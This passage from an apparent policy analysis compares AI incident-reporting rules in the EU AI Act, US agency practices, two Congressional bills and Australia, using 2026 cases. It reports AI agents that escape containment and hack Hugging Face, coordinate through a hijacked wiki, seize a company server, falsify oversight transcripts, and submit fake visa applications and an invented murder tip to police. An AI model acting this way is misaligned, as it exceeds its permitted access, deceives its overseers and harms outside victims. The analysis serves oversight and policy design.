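Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Küsters cites this exemption in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August analysis for the think tank cep, and adds that the reporting duty relates to market access. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* likewise says the duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and notes that the model chiefly responsible for the intrusion never reached the market.

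Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase more naturally describes a trial that a developer plans to run outside the laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI meant to keep its test in an isolated environment.

Commission officials have given at least three accounts of when the Act applies. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. An unnamed official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as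 happened with Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" against a provider whose loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

If the duties cover a model's whole life, a developer must watch for serious incidents during every test. If they begin only once a model has escaped and affected the market, the developer learns that the Act applied to its test only after the harm has occurred. Regnier's version also relies on "loss of control", which reopens the argument over whether OpenAI lost control of its agents or contained them badly.

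The lifecycle view also has a weakness in this case. It makes sense for a model that a company plans to release, because the company must start assessing a product's risks before it goes on sale. But OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model, so there was no later market entry that would give it duties in advance.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament go further, arguing that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to AFP. They also complained that the EU had shelved separate rules on liability. One of the four, Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations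 on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can nevertheless require mitigation and restrict dangerous models on the EU market. The two statements are compatible if the gap in the rules concerns unreleased models.

The strongest argument that Article 55 applied in July therefore rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. An exemption for testing before market entry doesn't naturally fit it. Removing a product's safety filters doesn't obviously turn it into a different model, so it would be a weak reply to say that OpenAI never sold the unfiltered version.

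### Reportable this time, perhaps not next time

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, writing in Lawfare on 19 October, conclude that the intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite their article for the view that the definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the attack. The article concludes the opposite about this case, so it does not support the argument that OpenAI had no duty to report.

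The title of the Lawfare article ends with "If We're Lucky", and luck could decide whether the duty applies. According to the published facts of the July case, a marketed model took part alongside the prototype, and the agents took private data from a company with many users. Another intrusion might have neither feature, and some of the year's other cases come close. Anthropic's internal research model compromised one company's application without any released model taking part, so the exemption for testing would be a much better defence there than in OpenAI's case. Google's models entered three companies but reportedly retrieved nothing, so little about those intrusions could be called serious harm to property or an infringement of rights.

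An even harder case arose in Germany, where OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki for software developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), and found that some agents had probed the site for security flaws. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the episode fits neither the Code's deadline for security breaches nor its deadline for serious harm. OpenAI treated it as misalignment, not as a security incident. Yet a regulator would want to hear about early signs such as thousands of agents coordinating on an outside website, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated through a message board.

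### OpenAI's notice and the AI Office's inquiry

Officials have not published the date of OpenAI's notice. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, after it identified its agents and before it announced the finding, which is well within the Code's five-day limit.

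That first contact may have been a briefing rather than the formal report. The same official said that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, confirms that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but gives no date.

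Reports conflict over whether OpenAI also notified the Commission about the German wiki. ABC Color and The Next Web say it did, relying on remarks Regnier made in early September. He confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI and was examining it, but declined to say when it arrived. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The conflict could be explained if Regnier was referring to the Hugging Face report when journalists asked him about the wiki, but his quoted words don't settle it.

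The facts are clearer for RubyGems, the software registry that OpenAI's agents used in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Independent researchers had made the incident public and alleged that agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv and Soares both present the report as required by the Act. The spokesperson is not reported as saying so, and Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

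On 29 August the AI Office used its new investigatory powers for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests for information. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other went to developers the Commission did not name and covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market.

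Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Punto Informatico, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed this at a summit in Dublin. She had convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The unnamed August requests covered almost exactly the same subjects, so it is unclear how much of the October inquiry was new.

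Hardwareluxx, relaying Euronews, reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary information insufficient and asked for more. Fischer and Presta summarize this as the AI Office judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. That judgment doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI's incident report broke the rules, because a regulator may want more detail than a lawful first report contains. Hardwareluxx states that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, mention no outcome.

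"Investigation" may also be too strong a word at this stage, since Mondaq describes requests for information as a tool used before formal proceedings. The Commission can make a simple request or issue a formal decision, and it has not disclosed which it used with OpenAI and Anthropic. The choice could determine whether the companies have to answer. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about AI systems but risks a fine if it replies with false or misleading information.

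If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These requests would do little about a prototype that nobody sells. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut the model down and switched to another. He suggests that regulators specify the precautions they may demand, such as limits on internet access until a company has dealt with its safety problems.

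The office has about 125 staff, and both Benifei and Pandit think that is too few. AFP also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls.

The inquiry can go ahead without settling whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office could judge how well OpenAI managed those risks without ruling on the meaning of "serious incident".

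### What a voluntary notice proves

OpenAI's notice shows that the reporting channel works in a basic sense, since a developer knew whom to tell and apparently notified the Commission within a day of identifying its agents. It doesn't show that OpenAI believed it had a legal duty to report. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers within two weeks, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious lawyer would advise a client to report under those conditions even if the client probably had no duty to.

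The Commission's acceptance of the report is weak evidence that the Act required it, because a regulator has no motive to refuse information that the sender might not have been obliged to give. Commission officials' statements that the Act covers the case are better evidence of how they will enforce it, but the Commission is defending the reach of its own powers.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the rule fairly narrowly, since it reported its most serious known incident and not the others. This is plausible, but OpenAI may instead have reported the Hugging Face intrusion because it was about to become public anyway. Hugging Face had detected the intruder and was already asking who was responsible, whereas outside researchers revealed the RubyGems and wiki activity months after it began. It is also possible that OpenAI did not recognise the other cases as incidents at the time.

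A better test would be an intrusion that a developer discovers itself, that no victim has noticed, and that involves only an unreleased model. Anthropic's search of its own records in July came closest. According to the Commission official, Anthropic told the Commission about its three cases before publishing them, when two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing. But Anthropic was about to publish, so the case doesn't show what a company would do if it preferred to keep an incident quiet.

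## Federal guidance and bills in the United States, and Australia's response

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten "key practices" for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. They define an incident as an agent breaking a limit that its operator set, whether or not anyone is hurt. This definition avoids the question of how much harm was done, which had to be answered before anyone could say whether California or the EU required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion.

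The practices are voluntary. Two bills in Congress would create binding duties that also apply without proof of harm. Neither had become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

### What counts as a control incident

In the wording that National Law Review reproduces, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. The policy may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

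The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An event can be both, and the July intrusion was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and very probably a control incident for OpenAI. The agencies also give examples that need not involve breaking into a computer, such as an agent that operates physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes payments. Anthropic's visa applications resemble the example of contacting outsiders, though they fall far short of the trigger in the state laws.

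Unlike the state laws, the agencies' definition does not require harm or evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Developers can apply it more easily, because their logs may show that an agent broke a limit but won't show what later happened to the passwords the agent copied.

A definition based on limits has a weakness that one based on deaths does not, because each operator chooses its own limits. A developer that gives its agents open internet access and few rules may record fewer control incidents than a stricter competitor running a similar model. Including "implicit" limits in the definition reduces this advantage, since an operator can hardly claim that it permitted break-ins by never writing a rule against them.

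The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, if an agent tries to reach an outside server and a filter blocks the connection, the event is a near miss because the agent has not got out. If the agent had got out but done no damage, the agencies would classify the event as a control incident. It would be only a near miss under Wei and Heim's scheme, which classifies events by how close they came to causing harm.

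### Three cases at the edge of the definition

In an attack called a prompt injection, an agent summarising web pages might find hidden text instructing it to email its operator's customer list to a stranger, and obey. The agencies would not treat this as a control incident, because an adversarial source directed the agent, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer defends the distinction by arguing that in a prompt injection someone is trying to make the system misbehave, while in a control incident nobody told it to. Investigators do need to know which happened, because the remedies differ. But a company may not know the cause for weeks, and until it does, it cannot apply a definition that depends on the cause.

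If the hidden text asks only for the list, and the agent breaks into a locked database to get it, the break-in looks like the agent's own choice. The July intrusion raises a related problem, because the agents that joined it were reading messages from other agents on a shared board. The senders were neither the operator nor adversaries in any ordinary sense, so the agents that joined were probably still "uninstructed". But a misbehaving agent could also be classed as an adversarial source, and most of the attack would then fall outside the definition.

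Cases involving careless instructions are harder to classify. If an operator tells an agent to delete old accounts but describes them so badly that live accounts match, an agent that deletes the live accounts has followed its instructions. The tests at Irregular in which a real company shared the fictional target's name were similar. A developer could argue that its model attacked the target it was given. The counterargument is that the operator intended the attack to stay inside a simulation, which is an implicit limit. This counterargument is stronger for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its targets were real and carried on, than for a model that never realised. The agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so an operator's mistake does not by itself take an event outside the definition.

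The reference to implicit limits probably also covers the false murder tip. Anthropic's instructions allowed the model to fill in forms, but it is hard to believe they allowed it to give the police invented evidence.

The definition applies most clearly when an agent crosses a limit without affecting anyone outside the company. Early in July, about a week before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's own servers. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts whether or not it affects outsiders, so this one would qualify. Neither California's Act nor OpenAI's proposed amendment to it would clearly have required a report. Whether smaller internal events qualify depends on the word "significant", which the definition gives no way to measure. The agents that falsified a command in their own transcripts, for example, compromised a means of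 oversight, but did so in small trials.

### The three reporting practices

The eighth practice is to notify the parties whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with responders. In July this would have meant notifying Hugging Face, the Modal customer whose application the agents took over, and the owners of the outside accounts they used. It would also have meant notifying the owners of all 15 systems that ran Anthropic's malicious package.

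Under the ninth practice, a company should first meet its legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at NIST and the Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which system it compromised. The tenth practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as The Vanguard USA quotes it.

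Few companies currently have a legal duty to report to CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, only federal civilian agencies had to do so in November. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require covered organisations to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred. But CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its final rule, which was still awaiting White House approval in November. The Act was written for organisations that are attacked, so it may do little to make a developer report an attack by its own agents.

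To make reports accurate, operators should also keep time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter, preserve the model's weights and its rejected actions, and have people verify key facts. They should check their findings with models from outside the family under investigation. METR's inquiry may not have met the last of these standards, since it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

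The practices cover a broad range of incidents, make clear whom to notify and give useful advice on what to report. But they ask only for reports "as early as feasible", with no fixed deadline and no fine for companies that fail to report. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in National Law Review, still expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would give companies some reason to follow the practices, but it would also give their lawyers reason to worry about the detailed records the agencies recommend, because the document does not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court.

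### Whether the practices overlook victims

The security executive who wrote TechRadar's column objects that the practices serve the laboratories and neglect their victims. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Its monitoring advice covers the model, its software, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act in someone else's systems. Developers are also told to revoke only the credentials they control, which leaves victims to find and cancel the rest.

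The objection is partly right. The columnist acknowledges that the eighth practice tells developers to notify affected parties, so the agencies did consider victims. But victims get little advice on what to do after receiving a notice, and developers are not required to send one.

His best argument is that late notice can leave a victim little time to save evidence. He writes that companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, so a victim with that policy would have had six days to save its logs from the day of the breach. He also complains that the definition excludes prompt injections, but this matters less to a victim, which can report an intrusion as a cybersecurity incident regardless of why the agent did it. His recommendations favour the kind of monitoring that security vendors sell, but that doesn't weaken his point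 about logs.

### The White House's demand and Emil Michael's assignment

The White House has used stronger language than the agencies but has not yet gone further than them in law. On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

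Days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the murder tip, the Force said that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. It said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF FM (RMF24, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*).

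At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer observes that the Force has a wider remit than the key practices because it includes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its rules.

On 17 October Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The earlier declaration was therefore probably a political demand rather than a binding requirement, since the Force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Clayton said more firmly that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack.

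Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, had addressed a different weakness five days earlier. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says developers must notify the government when problems arise, but officials won't simply wait for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify and enforce compliance. Such audits could uncover unnoticed incidents if they included a search of the company's logs.

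The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due by about 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October. In early December company representatives met officials to discuss the September accord. They undertook to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), and an independent committee that will assess compliance is due to meet by 31 January. These dates concern controls and audits, not incident reports. It is unclear whether Michael has issued his reporting process.

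NIST's longer-term plans also remain voluntary. MeriTalk describes a NIST road map for updating the government's core guidance on incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also intends to examine what AI incident reports should contain, but has set no deadlines. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the road map grew out of a workshop on 14 May, whose participants recommended common reporting formats, consistent terms for classifying incidents and stronger contract provisions on notification. Such provisions could have governed how quickly Irregular told its customers about their models' intrusions.

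### Representative Moran's bill

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make reporting compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, using thresholds based on capability or other measures. This avoids a fixed computing threshold, but nobody would know who was covered until the Secretary issued regulations, which could take 180 days after enactment. A covered developer would then have to report any of the following:

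- behaviour expressing an attempt to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at it, or a model's own attempt to move weights without permission
- capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that poses serious risks
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, where this could have serious implications for security or public safety
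- capabilities that could materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a near miss involving any of these, if it would have posed a serious risk and only luck or somebody else's action prevented it

The Secretary could add further categories by regulation.

The first item covers the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents gained unauthorised access to systems. OpenAI might invoke an exception for behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. That argument would be stronger than in California, where the comparable exception concerns deception, because a hacking test does call for unauthorised access. But Moran's exception applies only if the evaluation was the sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. On the last condition, OpenAI could cite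 its finding that the models were far less likely to attack infrastructure under the conditions used in ChatGPT. However, ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, and one of the two models was already on sale.

Even if OpenAI won that argument, the third item might still require a report. It has no exception for evaluations and applies to a dangerous capability before the model has attacked anyone. This is the bill's widest departure from the state laws, but it makes the reporting deadline harder to apply. A developer has seven days from the date on which it knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity "has occurred". Unlike an intrusion, a capability emerges gradually during training, so two developers could honestly start counting from different days.

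Moran's near-miss clause is narrower than the agencies' definition because it excludes cases in which a safeguard prevented the harm. A developer would not have to report an agent's attempt to steal weights if the developer's own filter stopped it, but would if the attempt failed because an outside server happened to be down. This limits reports to near misses in which the developer's defences failed, which should keep the number manageable. The first item is far broader because it has no severity threshold, and a developer might see models try to circumvent safeguards many times a week.

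A developer's first report would contain only what it knew at the time, and supplements would follow. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing serious risk. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas and conduct investigations, powers that Cal OES lacks under California's Act. Fines could reach $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offence.

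In return, the bill includes a safe harbour. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would remain liable for the underlying incident if a plaintiff or prosecutor could prove the case with independently obtained information. California's attorney general could still have sued OpenAI over an intrusion that both companies had publicly described, but could not have relied on OpenAI's report.

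### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July. Its reporting duty would apply to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. Like California's Act, it uses the term "critical safety incident" and has four triggers, but three of them require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model. The deception trigger excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour.

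Removing the injury condition from "loss of control" would probably make the July intrusion reportable, although OpenAI could still call it a containment failure. The trigger could also cover the takeover of OpenAI's own server, since it doesn't require anyone outside the company to be affected.

The bill's deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The required contents are nearly the same, though the government could add more by regulation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports but could not subpoena further information. The Secretary of Commerce could separately order a developer to suspend a model, including one used only internally, if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would not have applied in July unless officials had expected harm on the scale of California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

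| Part of the rule | Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date of text | 23 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Duty-holder | Developers designated by the Secretary of Commerce | Developers training models above 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Attempts to escape control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Access to weights, deception, loss of control, or qualifying harm |
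| Clock | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster if serious harm is imminent or continuing | 72 hours |
| Penalty | Up to $2 million per violation, counted daily | Up to $10 million per violation, counted daily, for breach of an emergency order; less clear for a missed report |
| July intrusion | Reportable, with some doubt over the exception for evaluations | Probably reportable as a loss of control |
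| Status on 30 November | Not enacted | Not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. These three states use the same narrow trigger for reports, which the bill would replace with a broader federal one. However, the bill does not make the override depend on the federal duties remaining valid. If a court struck down those duties but left the override in place, developers might not have to report incidents to anyone.

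Another proposal, a Senate bill mentioned in The Vanguard USA, would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Which texts came before the public cases

Moran's draft is dated 23 days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the intrusion could not have shaped it. By covering unauthorised access and evasion of oversight, the draft therefore had modest success in anticipating a new kind of case, although its breadth made success more likely.

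The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a week after Hugging Face's disclosure and two days after OpenAI identified its agents, but the bill came from a discussion draft published about seven weeks earlier. The draft had a 15-day reporting deadline. The sponsors' statements indicate that they had followed the news, and they may have shortened the deadline in response. The bill is best treated as partly a response to the July case, so its success on that case is weaker evidence of how well it would work in the next one.

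The key practices clearly respond to the summer's incidents, though the agencies' work on AI incidents began earlier. ExecutiveGov traces the practices to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quoted that plan, whose stated aim was to minimise the impact on critical services and infrastructure when AI systems fail. By October the agencies were also concerned with agents that break their limits without affecting such services or infrastructure.

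### Australia after the Medicare breach

OpenAI apologized for notifying Australia late, but the apology did not oblige it to give earlier notice next time. It is unclear whether the Australian government has since proposed or adopted its own reporting duty.

The American texts would give Australia only limited help. The eighth key practice calls for notifying any party whose system an agent compromised, and nothing in it suggests that foreign governments are excluded, but it is voluntary. Moran's bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion to the Secretary of Commerce, who could share the information with other "agencies", but the bill takes its definition of that word from a US statute that covers only American government bodies. It would not require the Secretary or OpenAI to warn the Australian government.

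An Australian law could specify which office companies must contact and set a deadline. It would have to bind companies whose models run and whose staff work abroad. The EU does this by attaching duties to the sale of models in its market. Australia could do the same, but it would then face the question of whether such a duty covers a model its developer is still testing, which has divided lawyers in Europe.

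## Testing reporting criteria against sets of past incidents

A government drafting a reporting law, in Australia or elsewhere, can test a proposed trigger on past incidents. One detailed example is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which develops a set of criteria and applies them to ten real incidents. The study is dated April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

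Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* aims to pick out incidents that countries need to handle together, which is a different aim from that of SB 53 or the AI Act. An incident can deserve a report to a national office without needing an international response, so a "no" in the study doesn't mean the developer should be free to stay silent. The study's method is more useful for domestic rules than its results are.

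### From 27 candidates to eight questions

Gomez and colleagues listed 27 features of an incident that might matter, drawing on SB 53, the AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice, and the rules used in other fields, including public health, nuclear power, finance and aviation. They kept a feature if it was relevant to the decision to escalate, had a precedent elsewhere, and could be judged by an assessor with the information likely to be available. They dropped intent, partly because investigators can rarely establish it early. The international health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

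The result is a flowchart of eight questions, which an assessor answers in order:

1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help cause the incident? If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in while investigators look further.
2. **Scope.** Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as the military?
3. **Immediate danger.** Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down? Any "yes" escalates the incident at once.
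4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges the group as a whole.
5. **Severity.** Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Does the harm cross borders in a way that calls for international action? Confirmed harm in two jurisdictions is enough to escalate.
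7. **Permanence.** Has the incident done irreversible damage with consequences in other countries? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Did the incident come close to level 4 harm through a failure that other developers or countries might share? If so, send an alert.

An alert offers information or help without mobilising anyone. An incident that gets through all eight questions with no result ends as a "discard".

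### How the ten incidents came out

The researchers chose incidents from four high-risk areas (manipulation and psychological harm, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks) and deliberately added some awkward cases. Under the criteria, five incidents were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. The table gives the question that decided each outcome, according to the study's appendix.

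| Incident | Outcome | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage by Chinese state-linked hackers using Claude Code | Escalate | Severity |
| Sexualised images of real people, made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Spread |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Spread |
| An agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
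| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Cause: no confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | Cause: AI only a possible means of detection |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity, judged as a group |
| Russian disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate | Severity, judged as a group |

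The researchers then changed the facts to see when the outcome would change. If an AI had helped with the ricin, that case would have escalated at once. If thieves had used the access tokens exposed at Moltbook to move money, the Moltbook case would have gone from an alert to an escalation. Such variants take little effort and show which single fact decides a case, so drafters can consider whether it should.

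The appendix and the main text sometimes disagree. In the main text, the espionage case crossed a "red line" under SB 53, but in the appendix it met none of the conditions for immediate danger and was escalated on severity. In one passage, the severity question catches the Grok images, but in another they are rated level 3, too low to escalate on severity. The harm to chatbot users is rated level 3 in the text and level 4 in the appendix. A bigger problem is that the researchers discarded the targeting systems case as military, even though the published flowchart excludes no field and they rated the case the most severe of the ten.

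These differences change the outcome only in the military case. But they arose even though one team was applying its own criteria to its own summaries of the facts, and a regulator and a developer's lawyer would presumably disagree more.

### Why slow harms slip past a severity scale

The study's most useful finding concerns harms that build up gradually across a large population, such as the Grok images and the harm to chatbot users. Both escalated, but the severity scale contributed almost nothing to that result.

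Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start date or single cause, and for any one user, nobody can say whether it would have happened without the chatbot. Emotional dependence and distress also don't fit the upper levels of the severity scale, which describe tangible outcomes. The Grok case reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine them. It also doesn't account for who is hurt, although nearly 10% of the images that one group of researchers recovered showed minors in sexual activities.

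Both cases escalated because the harm crossed borders. But any lasting harm from a chatbot used worldwide crosses borders, so it will always meet that criterion. Either the harm stays escalated forever and officials learn nothing from the escalation, or they come to accept it as normal and miss it getting worse.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banking, where supervisors expect some fraud and act when losses rise above an agreed level. A hypothetical rule might require a developer to report when the share of affected users rises by a fifth. OpenAI would then have to report if its share rose from 0.07% to 0.084%, or about 100,000 more people a week. But companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users who show signs of a mental health emergency, while Anthropic has counted conversations in which Claude may distort a user's beliefs or choices.

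The question about patterns is also hard to apply to slow harms. It groups incidents only if they occur within about 30 days of each other when they share a technical cause, 60 when they involve a similar kind of deployment, and 90 when unrelated models behave similarly. Investigators connected the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after the events, and the flowchart has no way to reopen a closed window. Three of the four incidents in that group left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, so a reporting duty on developers would have missed most of the campaign however well its trigger was drafted.

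### What the study leaves untested

The researchers call an outcome correct when it matches their own view of which of the ten incidents ought to escalate. No separate panel decided this beforehand. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently, and they recommend repeating the exercise with policymakers, developers and the public.

The set also contains no trivial events; the three discarded incidents all failed on cause or scope. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. Under the appendix's interpretation, none of the ten incidents met a condition for immediate danger, so the only evidence on the question the researchers care most about comes from invented variants such as the ricin one.

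### A procedure for testing a reporting rule

A test of a domestic duty to report could fill these gaps with six steps.

1. Fix the rule's text. Use one dated version, without later guidance or amendments.
2. Fix the facts by date. For each event, prepare one file of what the developer knew on the day of discovery, another for the day a report would have been due, and a third for the day of the test.
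3. Give the files to several readers who had no part in writing the rule and can't see one another's answers. Ask them to judge each element of the trigger separately.
4. Accept "unclear" as an answer, and record the reason for it.
5. Compare the answers with a list, drawn up by other people, of the events that deserved a report. Count the catches and the misses.
6. Repeat all this with trivial events and count the needless reports.

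The date of a file can change the test's result. For the Hugging Face intrusion, a reader given the facts public on 4 August, when a report under SB 53 would have been due, has no evidence of deception. The same reader might answer "unclear" if given the facts public on 26 August, which include the falsified transcripts. A test that used only the later file could credit the law with a report that nobody would have known to send. But OpenAI held the transcripts all along, so a good file would also separate what a company had noticed from what it had in its records but had not read.

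Readers will disagree about which incidents are reportable, and the test should measure how much. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. A simple percentage of agreement can hide such differences. Suppose two readers each judge four of 20 events reportable and agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two readers who each picked four events at random would agree on 13.6 on average. The first two readers also have only two reportable events in common.

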